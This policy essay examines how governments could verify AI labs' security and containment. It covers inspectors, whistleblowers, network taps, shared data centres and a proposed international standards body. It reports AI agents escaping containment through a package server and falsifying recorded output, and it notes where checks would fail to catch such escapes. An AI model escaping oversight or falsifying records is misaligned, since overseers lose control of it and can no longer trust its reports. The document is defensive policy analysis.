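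The commentary is about enforcing a slowdown, for example through a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, but the same access would also be very useful for checking containment. Inspectors could read internal warnings like those at OpenAI in May, and compare each test environment's network settings with what the company had declared.

To check security, inspectors could see who has permission to copy model weights and who has copied them. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and these recordings might show an engineer moving weights to a laptop.

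The read-only rule greatly limits what inspectors can check, though, because they can't attack the company's defences or put a model in a test environment to see whether it gets out. They would also miss failures at contractors such as Irregular unless the agreement covered those contractors, in which case a third country might have to admit the inspectors too.

Whole-lab inspection needs no new technology, but it is probably the least politically feasible of the designs because it requires the most access and Trump opposes much milder international rules.

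### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on AI, which it calls layers. Because any single method can fail, the paper combines them so that a cheat would have to beat several at once. The rules concern the models, data and code in projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

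The table applies their layers to security and containment.

| Layer | How it works | What it could check here | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips run only approved system software and log what they do | Whether weights stay encrypted and open only on approved chips | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Some security rules within a computing cluster | Needs research and new equipment |
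| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing the chips do | Very little, because a small test would be lost in the margin of error | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Ignored alarms, and rules that affect daily work | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Workarounds and confusion over who is responsible | Could start with little preparation |
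| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Possibly hidden sites or concealed breaches | In use, but hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues caution that these options don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, but they think whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security rules that plainly affect their work. For example, an engineer would know whether she needs a colleague's approval to copy weights, but she might not know that a package server on another network has a route to the internet.

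They also suggest that chip features and network taps might verify that a model "remains highly contained". For example, these might show that the weights stay encrypted, that only approved chips can decrypt them, and that all uses of the model are known. The encryption mostly protects against theft. OpenAI's agents took no weights in July, so a check on encrypted copies could have found nothing wrong throughout the attack. A tap that recorded the cluster's connections to the outside world would be more useful for containment than one between the chips.

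The scale is also a poor fit, because Baker and colleagues focus on months of work on thousands of chips, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days. They warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. This matters for containment because a failure can begin with one agent.

Still, their way of breaking up the problem is useful. They separate four claims that an inspector would need to verify. For test environments, the equivalents would be:

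- The environments that the developer has declared are as it describes them.
- They meet the agreed rules.
- Nobody uses them for undeclared tests.
- The developer has no undeclared environments.

A developer that wants to cheat will do so on the claim that inspectors check least well. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance that this check detects the cheating, however good the other checks are.

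### What a random check can show

Suppose that a developer has 200 test environments and that 10 of them are misconfigured in a way that lets a model reach the internet. Inspectors don't have time to test them all, so they pick 20 at random. Their chance of picking at least one faulty environment is:

P = 1 − C(N−d, n)/C(N, n)

Here N is the number of environments (200), d is the number with a fault (10) and n is the number that the inspectors check (20). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only sound environments. It is about 34 per cent, which leaves a 66 per cent chance of finding a fault. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspectors would need to check about 51 environments, or a quarter of the total.

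Those figures apply only if a tester always recognises a fault. If each test of a faulty environment revealed the fault only half the time, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 would fall to about 40 per cent. A successful inspection would also typically find only one or two of the ten faults, so the developer would still have to check the other environments itself.

Inspectors also need a complete list to choose from, which is a bigger problem. If the list omits all ten faulty environments, they can test everything on it and find no faults. If it omits five, a sample of 20 from the remaining 195 has about a 42 per cent chance of including a faulty one. A developer could omit environments deliberately, or a team could set one up for a weekend and forget to register it.

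Counting chips won't reliably reveal the missing test environments. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, only one analysis supports the claim that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The survey also says that researchers have not studied active concealment closely enough. A test environment could run on a tiny fraction of that computing power, inside a known data centre.

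The result also applies only to the moment of the check. A developer with a week's notice can fix faults before the inspectors arrive, and an engineer can open a connection an hour after they leave. A random check is much more useful if the inspectors come at short notice and can also see a trustworthy record of every later change.

### Verification hardware and a shared data centre

Hardware could supply part of that record. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose two measures in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford. Developers would install special-purpose devices in their data centres to verify what the computers there are doing. Governments would also create a "mutually verified" data centre, with equipment that both sides had examined and trusted, to run tests on sensitive material without exposing it.

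For containment, two governments might agree that a test cluster may contact only ten approved addresses. A device at the edge of the cluster would record every connection and send the encrypted records to the shared data centre. A program that both governments have read would compare the records with the approved list and report only the number of violations.

This could detect an open internet connection within minutes, including one an engineer opened after an inspection. But it depends on covering every route out and approving the right addresses. If OpenAI's package server had been an approved address, the agents' traffic to it would have looked allowed. The inspectors would have needed another device on the far side of the server.

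For security, the same device could flag an unusually large transfer, such as a copy of the weights. It wouldn't detect an employee carrying the weights out on a disk, or a theft that happened before it was installed, and it couldn't show whether the company's other defences would stop a capable attacker.

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are less confident about detecting and responding to AI emergencies, rating this "no" today and "maybe" after five years. This is discouraging for containment, since an escaped model could well be such an emergency.

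The recording devices are still a research problem, partly because each government may distrust a processor supplied by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording a cluster's inputs and outputs that does not require a processor both governments trust. The method provides raw evidence of what the cluster did, and someone would still have to work out whether this complied with the rules.

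Better logs would be a more modest improvement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly protected by cryptography, as one kind of verification. Such trails would have addressed a weakness at OpenAI, whose agents were able to falsify recorded output in July. But they would protect a record only after the system made it, and an agent that controlled the system earlier could still feed it false information.

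Developers of verification tools also need to know what governments want to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Its examples include whether a particular model has passed certain tests and whether training follows agreed code and data. Governments that care about containment should probably ask now for tools that can check it, before others design the tools around training limits.

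### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on verification between the United States and China. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they consider complementary.

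The earlier designs fit these labels fairly well. Resident inspectors, interviews and whistleblower programmes count as oversight. A confidential test that reveals only whether a company met a rule counts as proof, and network taps and a shared data centre count as infrastructure.

Inspections, confidential tests and network taps might work better together, because a developer would find it much harder to get around all three than any one of them. For example, if a developer claims that a test environment has no internet access, an inspector could discover that staff had approved an exception and forgotten about it, but would see only some environments. A confidential test could prove, without revealing the firewall rules, that they block outside connections, but the developer might have submitted the wrong set of rules. A tap could record the traffic that leaves, but only on the cable where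 it is installed.

If a laboratory makes a security claim, such as that every copy of the weights is encrypted, oversight could be used to look for unrecorded copies, proof to confirm that the known copies are encrypted, and infrastructure to stop unapproved chips from decrypting them. Even together, these approaches couldn't replace tests in which skilled people try to break in, and few companies would invite a rival government to run such tests.

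Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and engagement with officials and industry. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it gives them a starting point that researchers from both sides have accepted. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together.

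### Inspectors as spies

The main objection to foreign inspection is that it could help spies. An inspector might steal training methods or model weights, or learn where a laboratory's defences are weak and tell a government that wants to attack it. Publishing verification methods carries a milder version of this risk because, as Scher acknowledges, evaders could use them as a guide.

This objection is especially strong against whole-lab inspection. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes giving inspectors the same visibility as a chief information security officer, the executive in charge of a company's defences, which is probably the view that would be most useful to an attacker.

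The commentary answers that inspectors would change little because secrets leak anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, while foreign states can bribe insiders or hack in. This is reasonable for research ideas but is a bad argument for letting foreigners inspect security. Inspections are meant to make theft harder, and a company whose secrets are already easy to steal has poor security. An inspector's access would make it much easier for a state to attack that company.

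The commentary also suggests that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers or poisoning its training data. There are better replies to the espionage objection, because this one would require a government to admit inspectors whose employer might later use what they had learned for sabotage.

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors answer an agreed question but hides unrelated secrets, as chemical plants may do. This approach can mostly protect secrets during containment inspections. For example, to measure how quickly a company notices a staged escape, inspectors need the traffic records and the time of the response, but not the model's weights or training methods.

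Managed access works less well for weight security, because the details a host most needs to hide, such as the rules that trigger an alarm when somebody copies weights, are often the ones inspectors came to check. The host could also call something secret because it is embarrassing. An agreement could require a host that refuses a request to offer other evidence on the same point, and let inspectors report the host if that evidence isn't good enough. But inspectors would still have to accept some claims on trust.

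Testing at a shared, neutral site keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratory. The company sends a model or its records there. This suits tests of how well a model can escape, but the company can't send its guards, employees and working network. It could build a copy of its test environment at the site, but the copy might not include a mistake that an engineer recently made in the original.

The shared site also creates new security problems. Every extra copy of the weights needs protection, and a site that held unreleased models from several countries would be a very attractive target. Both governments would also have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips for verification, and China would have good reason to suspect hardware designed in America. Neutral premises are a reasonable place to test models and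 examine records, but they can't replace visits to the laboratories.

Automated checks are designed so that nobody sees the secrets. In Confidential Computing, the developer and the inspectors each give encrypted material to a program that both can examine beforehand. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's material, then signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect current implementations to be hackable.

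Somebody also has to decide who may read the test. A developer that can read the test can prepare for it and perhaps cheat, but one that can't has to worry that the test will extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the test program output very little, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

Pass-or-fail reporting works better for limits on training than for security. A "fail" on a training limit shows that a company broke the rules, but it doesn't help anyone steal from the company. A rival that sees a "fail" on weight protection learns that an attack might succeed. The program could first give the result to the developer and the developer's government, with a deadline for repairs, and tell the foreign government later. This would reduce the danger considerably, but the foreign government would have to wait and then find out whether the repair had worked.

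### A body that sets standards and records failures

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) called in October for an international body on containment, a less intrusive measure than foreign inspection. Its 420 signatories include a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The letter accepts that the failures were partly a problem of unpredictable models and partly one of careless cybersecurity, and asks for work on both. It makes three recommendations:

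- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should initially keep those models disconnected from the internet.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for containment that allows a model more outside access, and should record and track containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

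Disconnection, often called airgapping, would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took, as long as it applied to the package server too. It would also have prevented the accidental connections at Irregular. It is one of the easier measures for an inspector to check, because a cable or a wireless link is easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in firewall rules. Since the letter covers organisations that test models, the rule would apply to contractors and government institutes as well as developers.

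Some tests need the internet, such as the British institute's tests in July. For these, the proposed body would have to decide how much freedom to give a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, which would be its most difficult job.

The letter does not propose inspectors or specify who would force a company to report. A register would help researchers learn from failures. But it would list only those that somebody had detected and was willing to disclose, so the most open companies could appear to have the most failures.

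### Cost, intrusiveness and the effect on practice

The table compares the designs with the letter's proposal. The ratings are rough because none of these arrangements has operated at frontier developers in several countries.

| Arrangement | Cost | Intrusiveness | Likely effect on differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident foreign inspectors | Moderate, mostly pay | Very high | Potentially large, but only in countries that admit them |
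| Whistleblowers and interviews | Low | Moderate | Uneven, because it depends on whether staff can speak safely |
| Verification hardware and a shared data centre | Probably high | Moderate if the confidentiality measures work | Large for the few claims that the equipment can check |
| Standards body and failure register | Low | Low | More similar rules, with less certainty about actual practice |

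Resident inspection would be harder to staff than to fund. Ten inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, the low end of Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate for senior AI engineers. That is a little over half of the British institute's budget, but more than three times the $15 million that Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports for the main American testing centre. A few governments could easily share the cost, but they would struggle to find 100 people with the necessary skills whom both Washington and Beijing would trust.

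The number of countries in an agreement would affect who the inspectors worked for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time. If only the United States and China signed an agreement, they would therefore probably send their own officials to inspect each other's laboratories, which carries the greatest risk of espionage. A wider agreement could use inspectors who worked for neither government.

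One proposal is for a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Its monitoring network would use information such as electricity data, chip exports and patterns in cloud use. This information could reveal a large undeclared training project, but it would almost certainly not have revealed a few agents leaving through a package server. An organisation concerned with containment would need monitoring inside the laboratory or routine visits.

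Either arrangement would also have to give inspectors a role that Chinese rules don't yet provide. In The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that no independent evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory during development. Delo adds that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. American companies, by contrast, have begun to let outsiders in, under conditions the companies set.

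Verification should begin before every design is ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority and precedents to let governments close its gaps quickly if they later want to. The scientists' proposed body could be such a system. It could begin with containment standards and incident reports, but its founding agreement should also let it visit a member that invites it. Once a few members had accepted visits, the body would know how to conduct them and could more easily ask the other members to accept them.
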